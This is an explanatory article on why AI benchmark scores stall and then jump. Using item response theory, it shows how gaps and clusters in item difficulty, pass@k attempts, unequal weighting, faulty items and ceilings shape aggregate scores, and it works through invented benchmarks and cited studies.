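# How the mix of easy and hard questions makes benchmark scores stall and then jump

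## What does a single benchmark score average over?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI models, today mostly the large language models behind chatbots. The main result is usually one number, the share of questions a model gets right. People compare this score across models to track how fast AI is improving. On some benchmarks, the score hardly changes as models get much larger, then rises sharply.

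A benchmark score may stall and then jump because of the mix of questions in the test. If a benchmark has many easy questions, many hard ones and few in between, a steadily improving model will master the easy questions well before it can answer the hard ones, and its score will stay flat until then. Checking whether this explains a real case requires looking at the results on easy and hard questions separately.

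### Items and the aggregate score

An item is one question or task that evaluators score separately. The aggregate score is the average of the item scores, with every item counting the same. If Y is 1 for an item that the model gets right and 0 for one that it gets wrong, then on a benchmark of N items

aggregate score = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

Here is an invented benchmark with five items and three models:

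| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models that solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Aggregate score | 60% | 60% | 80% | |

Models A and B have the same score, but A solves item 3 and fails item 4, while B does the opposite. The right-hand column is a rough first measure of how hard each item is. A leaderboard that shows only the bottom row omits that column.

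Real leaderboards have plenty of pairs like A and B. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, score 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven items. OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug does better on logic puzzles with three objects. Models with similar scores can also differ within a single task. On 250 items about humorous edits to names, two other models get 109 and 113 right, but one is about 30 percentage points ahead when the correct answer is option A, and the other is about 35 points ahead when it is option C. A single score therefore averages over subjects and over details as trivial as the position of the correct answer.

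Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, counted how often pairs of models give different answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Among models that score above 60%, any two differ on 16% to 38% of the questions. Sometimes both answers are wrong, so these percentages overstate how much the models differ in which questions they get right. Even so, the same score is weak evidence that two models can do the same things.

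### Chance level and ceiling

The useful range of a benchmark's scores starts at the chance level, the score that guessing earns, and rarely spans the full 0 to 100%. On multiple-choice questions, the chance level is one divided by the number of options, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses as the score for the weakest models. With four options, this is 25%. On open questions, where the model has to produce a number or text, the chance level is about 0%.

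Guessing raises low scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score 40% on average, because it gets the 20% it knows plus a quarter of the remaining 80%. A rise from 25% to 40% therefore means the model has gone from knowing none of the answers to knowing a fifth of them.

The upper end is the ceiling, the highest score a model can reach. It is below 100% if some items are faulty. If the answer key is wrong for 5 of 100 items, a model that answers everything correctly gets 95%.

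### The item curve

None of this yet describes how a score should move as models improve. For that, each item needs an item curve, which gives the probability of solving the item as a function of how capable the model is. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams, supplies a standard one:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this curve and two simpler versions of it to language models' answers to school mathematics and general-knowledge questions in several languages. The symbols mean the following.

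- θ (theta) is the model's ability, its position on an assumed single scale of capability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. It is the ability at which a model is halfway between chance level and certain success.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near b.
- c is the chance level.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it equals one half.

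Take a four-option item with c = 0.25, difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, and three models of different ability:

| Ability θ | a(θ − b) | σ | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 33.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 91.1% |

The model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 100%. The gap between the outer rows reflects the item's discrimination, and here the strongest model is 57 points ahead of the weakest. If a were 0.5 with everything else unchanged, the weakest model would succeed 53.3% of the time and the strongest 71.7%. The gap would be only 18 points, and an evaluator would learn much less from the item about which model is better.

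The numbers on the ability scale have no meaning of their own. Adding 5 to every θ and every b doesn't change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

The bigger assumption is that one number per model is enough. As long as a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a better predicted chance on every item, and two models with equal θ have the same predicted chance on each item. OpenBuddy and Smaug do not fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues handle such cases by placing every model and item on a map and lowering the predicted chance of success as the distance between a model and an item grows. A single scale is probably a fair first approximation for explaining why an average stalls, but it is poor at predicting which of two closely matched models will solve a given item.

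In exams for people, the parameter c stands for guessing. For language models, according to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), it may instead reflect memorised answers, a preference for certain options or the wording of the prompt. In the paper's experiments comparing curves with and without c, keeping c works consistently better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but results on the other benchmarks are mixed.

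With a curve for every item, the expected aggregate score at ability θ is just the average of the curves:

S(θ) = (P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + P_N(θ)) / N

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, predict benchmark scores this way, with c set to zero. The items in the sum can differ in all three parameters. The spread of their difficulties b, the benchmark's difficulty profile, strongly affects where S(θ) is flat and where it is steep.

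### Three horizontal axes

Nobody can read θ off a machine, so most charts of AI progress put something else on the horizontal axis.

Research papers most often plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) approximate compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. As is usual, they plot its logarithm, so each step to the right is a tenfold increase. News stories and trend charts tend to use the release date instead. The third option is the models' estimated ability, which analysts calculate from answers to individual items or, where those are not available, from average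 scores on many benchmarks, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

Whether scores stall or jump depends on which of these axes they are plotted against. In a hypothetical example, one model comes out in January 2022, uses 10²² FLOPs and scores 30%. A second comes out in January 2024, uses 10²³ and scores 40%. A third comes out in April 2024, uses 10²⁴ and scores 50%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores form a straight line, rising ten points for each tenfold increase. Plotted against release date, they rise at 5 points a year and then at 40 points a year, an eightfold acceleration. Plotted against compute itself, they slow sharply, because the second ten-point gain took ten times as much additional compute as the first.

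Truong and colleagues estimated ability (θ) for 6,612 checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training, and found that θ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. This suggests that a kink in a chart of benchmark scores against log compute is not usually a kink in ability. But the largest of those models has one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The slope and starting point of the line can also differ from one model to another, so a given amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed θ.

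Release dates are harder to link to any single factor, because compute, training data and training methods all change over time, and models come out at irregular intervals.

### The observation that needs explaining

The stall followed by a jump became a prominent research topic in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a chart of score against compute, the score for such an ability stays near chance level up to some threshold, then rises steeply.

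MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to mathematics. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or fewer did no better than guessing on it, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs scored well above chance. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scores stayed flat for longer. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models stayed at chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later scored above chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ training FLOPs, so the earlier flat scores were a bad reason to reject the approach.

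There is less data on how sharp these rises were than the charts suggest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results on three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. By Wei and colleagues' figures for GPT-3, the largest of these models used about thirteen times as much compute as the 13-billion one. There are no results for models between those two, so the rise from 8% to 80% could have been sudden or spread over the whole interval.

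The thresholds also depend on whether scale is measured in compute or parameters, and on which models are compared. Chinchilla and the largest Gopher used about the same compute, 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, but Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion, so a compute threshold does not correspond to a single model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though the PaLM model used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues pointed this out and named better training data as one likely reason.

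Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two leaderboard snapshots, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569, covering twelve benchmarks. None of the twelve showed scores staying flat and then rising sharply, though many of the curves were wavy and some declined at the largest model sizes. This is evidence against emergence as a general rule, but only weak evidence against a jump within one family of models, because pooling thousands of models from different developers would blur thresholds that fall at different points.

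The 2022 examples mostly start from chance level, where a model fails nearly everything. A score can also get stuck at 60% or 70%, with the easy items done and the hard ones out of reach, and then take off. Both patterns need an explanation, and there are quite a few candidates:

- The benchmark's items bunch together in difficulty, so that steadily growing ability brings few new items within reach for a while and then many at once.
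- Scores on easy and hard items move in opposite directions for a time and cancel out in the average, as Wu and Lo propose.
- The scoring rule gives no credit for partly correct answers and so hides improvement until the whole answer is right.
- Faulty items hold the score down until somebody repairs the benchmark.
- The test conditions change between one model and the next, for instance through a new prompt, more attempts or access to tools.
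- Training runs that differ only in their random starting point end in either failure or success, and the share of successes grows gradually with model size.
- Something inside the model changes abruptly, perhaps once its error in predicting text falls below a critical value.
- The underlying pace of improvement really did slow down and then speed up.

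## How can steady improvement look like a stall and then a jump?

A composition effect is a stall or jump in the score that comes from the benchmark's difficulty profile while the model's ability θ keeps growing at the same pace. We can use the item curves to work out where one will occur and how large it will be.

### The slope of the average

The expected aggregate score S(θ) is the average of the item curves, so its slope is the average of their slopes. Suppose that all items have the same discrimination a and chance level c, and differ only in difficulty b. The slope of one item curve is then

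P′(θ) = (1 − c) · K(θ − b), with K(x) = a · σ(ax) · (1 − σ(ax))

K is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a/4 when x = 0 and falls toward zero on both sides, with an area of 1 under it. So an item adds to the slope only while the model's ability is close to the item's difficulty. A small improvement barely changes the result if the model is so far below that difficulty that it still fails, or so far above it that it already succeeds.

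Averaging over N items gives

S′(θ) = (1 − c) · (K(θ − b₁) + K(θ − b₂) + … + K(θ − b_N)) / N

Apart from the factor 1 − c, the right-hand side is a smoothed density of items around θ. It places a small bump at each item's difficulty and adds up the bumps, which is how statistical software draws a smooth histogram. The factor 1 − c appears because guessing already earns c and leaves less to gain. For a large benchmark whose difficulties have density g(b), the same result reads

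S(θ) = c + (1 − c) · ∫ σ(a(θ − b)) g(b) db

S′(θ) = (1 − c) · ∫ K(θ − b) g(b) db

The score stalls where the profile has a gap, because the slope there is close to zero, and jumps where items cluster and the slope is high. If the items are spread evenly, the slope is constant and the score follows a nearly straight line. Assuming no faulty items, the area under S′ is always 1 − c, because the score has to climb from the chance level to 100%. So the points a model doesn't gain while crossing a gap remain available before or after it.

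Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same kind of integral in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, without assuming S-shaped item curves. They let a model's performance be any function of difficulty and treat the benchmark as equal weights placed along the difficulty axis, so the score is performance averaged over those weights. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts it in words, a benchmark's power to tell systems apart depends mostly on the items whose difficulty is close to the current frontier.

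### Three benchmarks and one steadily improving model

Take a = 2 and c = 0. A model's chance of solving an item is then 12% when its ability is one unit below the item's difficulty and 88% when it is one unit above. Here are three invented benchmarks with the same average difficulty:

- The gap benchmark has half its items at b = 0 and half at b = 6.
- The even benchmark has items at every difficulty from 0 to 6, in equal numbers.
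- The cluster benchmark has all its items at b = 3.

The last column of the table repeats the gap benchmark with four-option questions, so that guessing earns 25%.

| Ability θ | Gap | Even | Cluster | Gap, 25% chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| −1 | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 17.7% | 1.8% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 33.5% | 11.9% | 61.8% |
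| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 66.5% | 88.1% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 56.0% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 75.0% | 94.2% | 99.8% | 81.2% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

When a model's ability rises from 2 to 4, its score goes up by 1.8 points on the gap benchmark, 33 on the even one and 76 on the cluster. An equal rise from 4 to 6 then adds 24 points on the gap benchmark and only 12 on the cluster. Progress would therefore seem to almost stop and then speed up on the gap benchmark, but to start fast and then slow sharply on the cluster benchmark.

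Truong and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute raised ability by one unit, moving from 49% to 51% on the gap benchmark would take a hundred times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase would then add 24 points.

On the even benchmark, the score rises by about 16 points for each unit of ability between 1 and 5. The line bends only near its ends, where the smoothing extends beyond the easiest and hardest items.

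The cluster benchmark also stalls near zero, where its score rises only from 0.0% to 1.8% between θ = −2 and θ = 1. Over the next three units of θ, it climbs 86 points. Wei and colleagues called this pattern emergent, and a batch of equally hard questions is enough to produce it.

Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for three successively larger models. If all the sums are equally hard and guessing earns nothing, inverting σ converts these scores to a(θ − b) values of −4.6, −2.4 and 1.4. So aθ rose by 2.2 between the two smaller models and by 3.8 between the two larger ones. But the first step was a doubling in size and the second a thirteenfold increase, so per tenfold increase in parameters, aθ grew by 6.4 at first and by 3.4 afterwards. On these assumptions, the ability to add grew more slowly during the apparent jump than before it. I wouldn't put much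 weight on the slowdown, since a score of 1% rests on very few correct answers and a small error there changes the first rate a lot, but the rise from 8% to 80% doesn't require any acceleration.

With a 25% chance level, the score on the gap benchmark stalls at 62.5%, because the model solves the easy half and guesses a quarter of the hard half correctly. In general, the stall sits at c + (1 − c) times the share of easy items, where c is the chance level. The same formula gives the share of easy items from the score at the stall. If scores on a four-option benchmark are stuck at 70% and models are only guessing on the rest, the easy items make up (70 − 25)/75, or 60%, of the benchmark. Guessing also shrinks every gain by a quarter, so the step from 2 to 4 now adds 1.3 points and the step from 4 to 6 adds 18.

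### How wide a gap has to be

A gap causes a stall only if it is wide compared with the item curves. If the gap benchmark keeps the same difficulties but its discrimination drops from 2 to 0.5, each item's chance of success rises over a range four times as wide. Raising θ from 2 to 4 then adds 15.0 points, and raising it from 4 to 6 adds 15.1. The stall disappears because, at θ = 3, the easy items are still adding points and the hard ones have already started to.

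By the slope formula, the score slows down between two equal clusters only if they are more than about 2.6/a apart, which is 1.3 units of ability for a = 2 and 5.3 units for a = 0.5. Just above this threshold, the slowdown is too slight to notice on a chart. A plateau requires a gap several times as wide.

Real items differ in discrimination as well as difficulty, so their bumps in the formula for S′ have different widths. Items with low discrimination have wide bumps, and a few of them can keep a score rising slowly through a gap in difficulty between items with high discrimination.

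### How uneven real benchmarks are

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, agentic tasks, logic, science, instruction-following and medicine. For most of these benchmarks, they ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times per item. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far the average item would have to move to make the spread even. On 10 of the 25, this average distance was at least a tenth of the full range.

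So uneven profiles are common, but this measure doesn't distinguish a stall from a jump. On the scale from 0 to 6, items in both the gap benchmark and the cluster benchmark would have to move 1.5 units on average to be evenly spread. Sun and colleagues' other measure, the longest stretch of the difficulty axis without any items, does distinguish the two. That stretch covers the whole range for the gap benchmark and half of it for the cluster benchmark.

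Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 also makes it impossible to compare the width of a hole with the width of the item curves. A hole that covers a fifth of the range could be several units of ability wide on one benchmark and half a unit on another, where it would have no visible effect. The 10 benchmarks are therefore possible rather than confirmed cases of a composition effect.

Truong and colleagues' difficulty estimates for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, form a cluster. Their standard deviation is only 0.19, compared with 0.55 for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The formula predicts a steep rise on BoolQ once models reach the right ability, but Truong and colleagues found no predictable trend there among models of up to one billion parameters. These models may not have reached the cluster. Or the cluster may be partly an artefact, because the researchers'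 curves have no chance level, so items on which every model guesses will look equally hard.

Exams for people provide evidence against gaps in question difficulty. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, difficulties in structured tests roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has a single hump and a long tail of very hard items. Scores on a benchmark like that would rise quickly and then slowly, with no plateau in the middle. But a benchmark's designers may have merged an easy question set with a hard one, and questions that vary smoothly in difficulty for people may not do so for language models.

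An even spread of question difficulties is the safest design when nobody knows where on the scale the next improvement will fall. Sun and colleagues prove that it is the only profile that guarantees a score gain equal to the average improvement across all difficulties, wherever that improvement occurs. They also rewrote existing questions to fill gaps, and adding three of these per benchmark cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. However, new items affect the score only in proportion to their share of the benchmark. If one item in ten on the gap benchmark had difficulty 3, the step from 2 to 4 would add 9 points instead of 1.8, but if only three in a thousand did, the gain would barely exceed 1.8.

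### Limits of the explanation

If every item curve rises with ability, the average of the curves never falls. A difficulty profile can therefore nearly stall a score but can't lower it. A decline must have another cause, such as items on which stronger models do worse, a change in the test conditions, or sampling noise.

The steepness of a jump is also limited, because the slope of the average can't exceed the slope of its steepest item, which is (1 − c) · a/4. With a = 2, the limit is 50 points per unit of ability on open questions and 37.5 on four-option questions. If a score rises faster than that, either ability must have sped up or the items must be steeper than assumed.

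Under this model, the score keeps rising slightly during the stall. As ability rises from 2 to 4 on the gap benchmark, success on the easy items goes from 98.2% to nearly 100%, and on the hard ones from 0.03% to 1.8%. On a 200-item test, that adds three or four correct answers. The score of a single run varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so comparing one run at each ability level could show a gain anywhere from 0 to 4 points. Averaging many runs would reveal the small gain.

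A theorem by Sun and colleagues sounds more pessimistic. If an improvement is confined to a stretch of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect it, however often evaluators repeat the benchmark. If the stretch is wider than the gap, enough repeats will reveal the improvement. The two results differ because the theorem allows improvements that have no effect on items outside the stretch, whereas logistic item curves have tails that reach across any gap. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether a model that gets better at medium questions also gets slightly better at easy and hard ones. It probably does in most cases, but how much better has to be measured.

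### Unequal weights

So far every item has counted the same. If item i has weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, the slope becomes

S′(θ) = (1 − c) · (w₁K(θ − b₁) + w₂K(θ − b₂) + … + w_N K(θ − b_N))

A heavily weighted item acts like several items of the same difficulty. Weighting matters because many benchmarks group items into categories, and averaging over items gives a different result from averaging over categories.

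If a benchmark has 80 easy items at b = 0 and 20 hard ones at b = 6, a model with θ = 3 solves nearly all the easy items and almost none of the hard ones. Its score is about 80% when averaged over items, but about 50% when each group is a category and the two categories count equally. When later models solve the hard items too, the score jumps by about 20 points under the first method and 50 under the second. A leaderboard that switched from the first method to the second between releases would show a drop of about 30 points for an unchanged model.

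MMLU's weights are lopsided. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 77.55% of its items are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that gains 20 points on the technical subjects and nothing elsewhere therefore gains only 4.5 points overall, compared with 10 if the two groups counted equally. The paper argues that the imbalance goes beyond item counts, because the relation between an item's complexity and its difficulty differs between the domains.

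The same thing happens when analysts combine several benchmarks. On the ability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the answers would stay the same.

### Wide gaps between models

Charts show S(θ) only at the abilities of models that have been tested. With few models, the spacing between their abilities can create an apparent jump or hide a stall.

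Suppose three developers test different sets of models on the gap benchmark:

| Abilities of the models | Scores | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 49%, 51%, 75% | A stall, then a jump |
| 0, 3, 6 | 25%, 50%, 75% | A straight line |
| 2, 3, 7 | 49%, 50%, 94% | A stall, then a much bigger jump |

The middle row is perfectly straight even though the benchmark has no items between its two extremes. The even benchmark can mislead in the opposite direction. Models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 5 would score 6%, 18%, 33% and 82%, and the last step looks like a breakthrough only because the gap in ability is three times as large as the others.

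More models help if they fall inside the interval in question. Intermediate checkpoints from a single training run are useful for this because they add points to the curve without changing the architecture or training data.

### Attempts instead of ability

A model can also raise its score by trying each problem several times. Under the pass@k metric, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k independent attempts is correct. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats each doubling of k as a step that makes the benchmark easier. Accuracy can only rise as k increases.

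If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The aggregate score after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems. Truong and colleagues replace p with the item curve σ(a(θ − b)), which lets us calculate scores on the three invented benchmarks for more than one attempt. A model with θ = 3 scores 50% on each of them in one attempt.

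| Attempts k | Gap | Even | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 73.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 61.0% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The score on the gap benchmark again stalls and then jumps. Its hard problems have a 0.25% success rate per attempt, so ten attempts at each solve very few of them, while a thousand solve most.

The reason is the same as before. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the slope of the score against ln k is approximately the average of kp · e^(−kp) over the problems. Plotted against ln k, each problem's term is again a bump with an area of 1, centred at k = 1/p. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore adds to the slope mainly when k is around a hundred. The slope at k is a smoothed density of problems near p = 1/k on a logarithmic scale, so the score stalls when few problems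 have success rates near 1/k and jumps when many do.

### When failures follow a power law

When researchers gave models thousands of attempts at each problem, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, a constant times k^(−β), where k is the number of attempts. This is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this seems to contradict the arithmetic for a single problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law once k is large.

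Their answer is that the average includes some problems with tiny success rates. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates over the benchmark's problems, and let β, C and A be positive constants. The theorem has two directions:

- If f(p) behaves like C · p^(β−1) as p approaches 0, then for large k, −log(average success rate) behaves like C · Γ(β) · k^(−β).
- If −log(average success rate) behaves like A · k^(−β) for large k, then f(p) must behave like (A/Γ(β)) · p^(β−1) as p approaches 0.

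Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second direction also requires that f not oscillate wildly near zero and that there be no block of problems the model can never solve.

The derivation of the first direction is short, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a version in two lines. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with p around 1/k or smaller contribute, because the model has solved nearly all the others. In that region (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and f(p) is close to C · p^(β−1). Substituting u = kp gives

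F(k) ≈ C · ∫ p^(β−1) e^(−kp) dp = C · k^(−β) · ∫ u^(β−1) e^(−u) du = C · Γ(β) · k^(−β)

The integrals run from 0 to infinity, which adds only a negligible amount, and the last one is the definition of Γ(β). When F is small, −log(1 − F) is close to F, so the negative logarithm of the success rate follows the same power law.

The intuition for the reverse direction is that after k attempts, the remaining failures come mostly from problems with success rates below about 1/k. If failures fall as k^(−β), the share of problems with success rates below a small value x must shrink as x^β, so the density of success rates near zero is proportional to x^(β−1).

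Two benchmarks with the same score on one attempt can therefore have very different failure rates after repeated attempts. If the model has a 50% chance on every problem, the failure rate falls to 0.1% after ten attempts. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (β = 1), the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds the opposite case, in which the density of problems vanishes faster than any power of p near p = 0. Failures then also fall faster than any power law. Some benchmarks fit neither case. For example, if a benchmark has unsolvable problems, its failure rate levels off at a fixed value.

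### The mathematics experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The data came from earlier work by Brown and colleagues, who had sampled 10,000 attempts per problem. On each individual problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The averages over all 128 problems followed power laws:

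| Pythia model (parameters) | Exponent β |
|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 |
| 160 million | 0.280 |
| 410 million | 0.286 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 |

The exponent measures how much extra attempts help. To halve the negative logarithm of the success rate, the largest model needs about 6.5 times as many attempts, and the smallest about 36 times as many. In the difficulty profile, each tenfold-lower range of success rates contains 43% as many problems as the range above it for the largest model, and 64% as many for the smallest. So the number of problems falls more slowly with difficulty for the smallest model.

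Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated the exponents a second way, by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and working out which power law it implied. These estimates agreed closely with the exponents read off the aggregate curves. This is good support for the explanation, although both estimates use the same attempts on the same problems.

The theorem describes what happens when failures are rare, and much of the experiment lies outside that range. By the fitted law, the largest model solves about 1.6% of the problems in one attempt and 87% in 10,000, while the smallest goes from 0.03% to 26%. At a success rate of 26%, the negative logarithm of the success rate is 1.34 and the failure rate is 0.74, so the last step of the derivation, which treats the two as nearly equal, fails. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the straight line for the smallest model.

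A benchmark with 128 problems also can't have a true power-law tail. If even the hardest problem has a success rate above zero, the failure rate must eventually fall exponentially with more attempts, at a pace set by that problem. A power law can hold only up to roughly that point.

### How much a limited number of attempts can show

When a model gets many attempts at each problem, nearly all the information useful for predicting its pass@k curve comes from the hardest problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that distinguishing a problem with a 25% success rate from one with a 75% success rate barely helps predict the curve, and proposes spending the sampling budget on the hardest problems instead.

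*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how little evaluators can learn about how success rates are distributed from a few attempts per problem. If they make n attempts at each problem and count how many problems had each number of successes from 0 to n, these counts determine pass@k up to k = n. For larger k, the counts generally leave a range of possible values, even with an unlimited number of problems. In one example, success rates either spread evenly from 0 to 1 or take only a finite set of values, and both cases produce the same counts with 64 attempts per problem. Yet as k grows, the failure rate falls as a power law in the first case and eventually falls exponentially in the second.

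The uncertainty can be large in practice. Singh and Singh took existing data with 10,000 attempts per problem and asked how precisely the failure rate after 1,000 attempts could be estimated from just 16. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on MATH, the highest failure rate compatible with the counts from 16 attempts was more than 2,600 times the lowest. In the most favourable of their four cases, the highest was 1.5 times the lowest.

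One of the four cases has a real gap in its success rates. On 127 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the same Llama model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20%. After 50 attempts, the model is practically certain to have solved the other 126, and the expected score is 99.3%. The last problem needs about 500 further attempts to have an even chance of being solved. Here 64 attempts per problem were enough to predict the later failures almost exactly, because the hard problem's success rate was so far below the rest. On MATH, where several problems accounted for the remaining failures, the range of possible values at 64 attempts was still about 3%. Adding more problems to such a test makes the counts more precise, but only more attempts per problem extend the range of k that evaluators can measure without assuming a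 shape for the tail.

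## Why do scores level off before 100 per cent?

Nearly all the curves so far climb to 100% given enough ability or attempts, but real scores often level off earlier. A gap in the difficulty profile can cause this, but so can faulty items. The answer key may be wrong, the question may leave out information needed to answer it, or the program that checks answers may reject correct ones.

### The ceiling formula

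Suppose a fraction f of a benchmark's items is faulty, and a model that solves every sound item earns g on average on the faulty ones. The highest score it can reach is

ceiling = (1 − f) + f · g

| Share of faulty items f | g = 0 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 96.25% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |

The value of g depends on the fault. If the key to a four-option question is wrong, a model that works out the right answer gets nothing, while one that guesses gets a quarter of a point on average. If a question has two reasonable readings and the key accepts only one, g is probably around a half. If the checking program is too lenient, g is close to 1, and the fault does not lower the ceiling, but the score overstates what the model can do.

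A model can also earn points on faulty items if its training data contained the expected answers. So g can rise over time, which raises the ceiling, even if nobody repairs the items.

We can also use the formula to find an upper limit on f · (1 − g) from an observed score. If a model has scored 80%, the ceiling must be at least 80%, so f · (1 − g) is at most 20%.

### Why the last points are worth more

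A rise from 90% to 95% removes half of the model's errors, while the same five-point rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

On the cluster benchmark from the previous section, where all items are equally hard and a = 2, raising the score from 50% to 55% takes 0.10 more units of ability. Raising it from 90% to 95% takes 0.37, and from 95% to 99% takes 0.83. A model whose ability grows at a constant rate therefore seems to slow down near the top, even if no item is flawed.

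Error rates correct for this only if we count errors from the ceiling. With a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 85% to 90% halves the errors that the model could still avoid, from 10 points to 5. If we count from 100%, the same rise removes only a third of the errors. If the ceiling is really 92%, the rise removes 5 of the 7 avoidable points, or 71%. When scores are close to the ceiling, a small mistake in estimating it can greatly change the measured improvement.

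### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common levelling off is among 60 text-only benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest reachable score, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but still well below it.

The index of clustering uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%.

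1. Replace the number of items by an effective number, n_eff = √n. For Math-500 this is 22.4.
2. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the two scores, SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]. This gives 3.4 percentage points.
3. Divide the actual difference by the standard error, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE. One point divided by 3.4 is 0.30.
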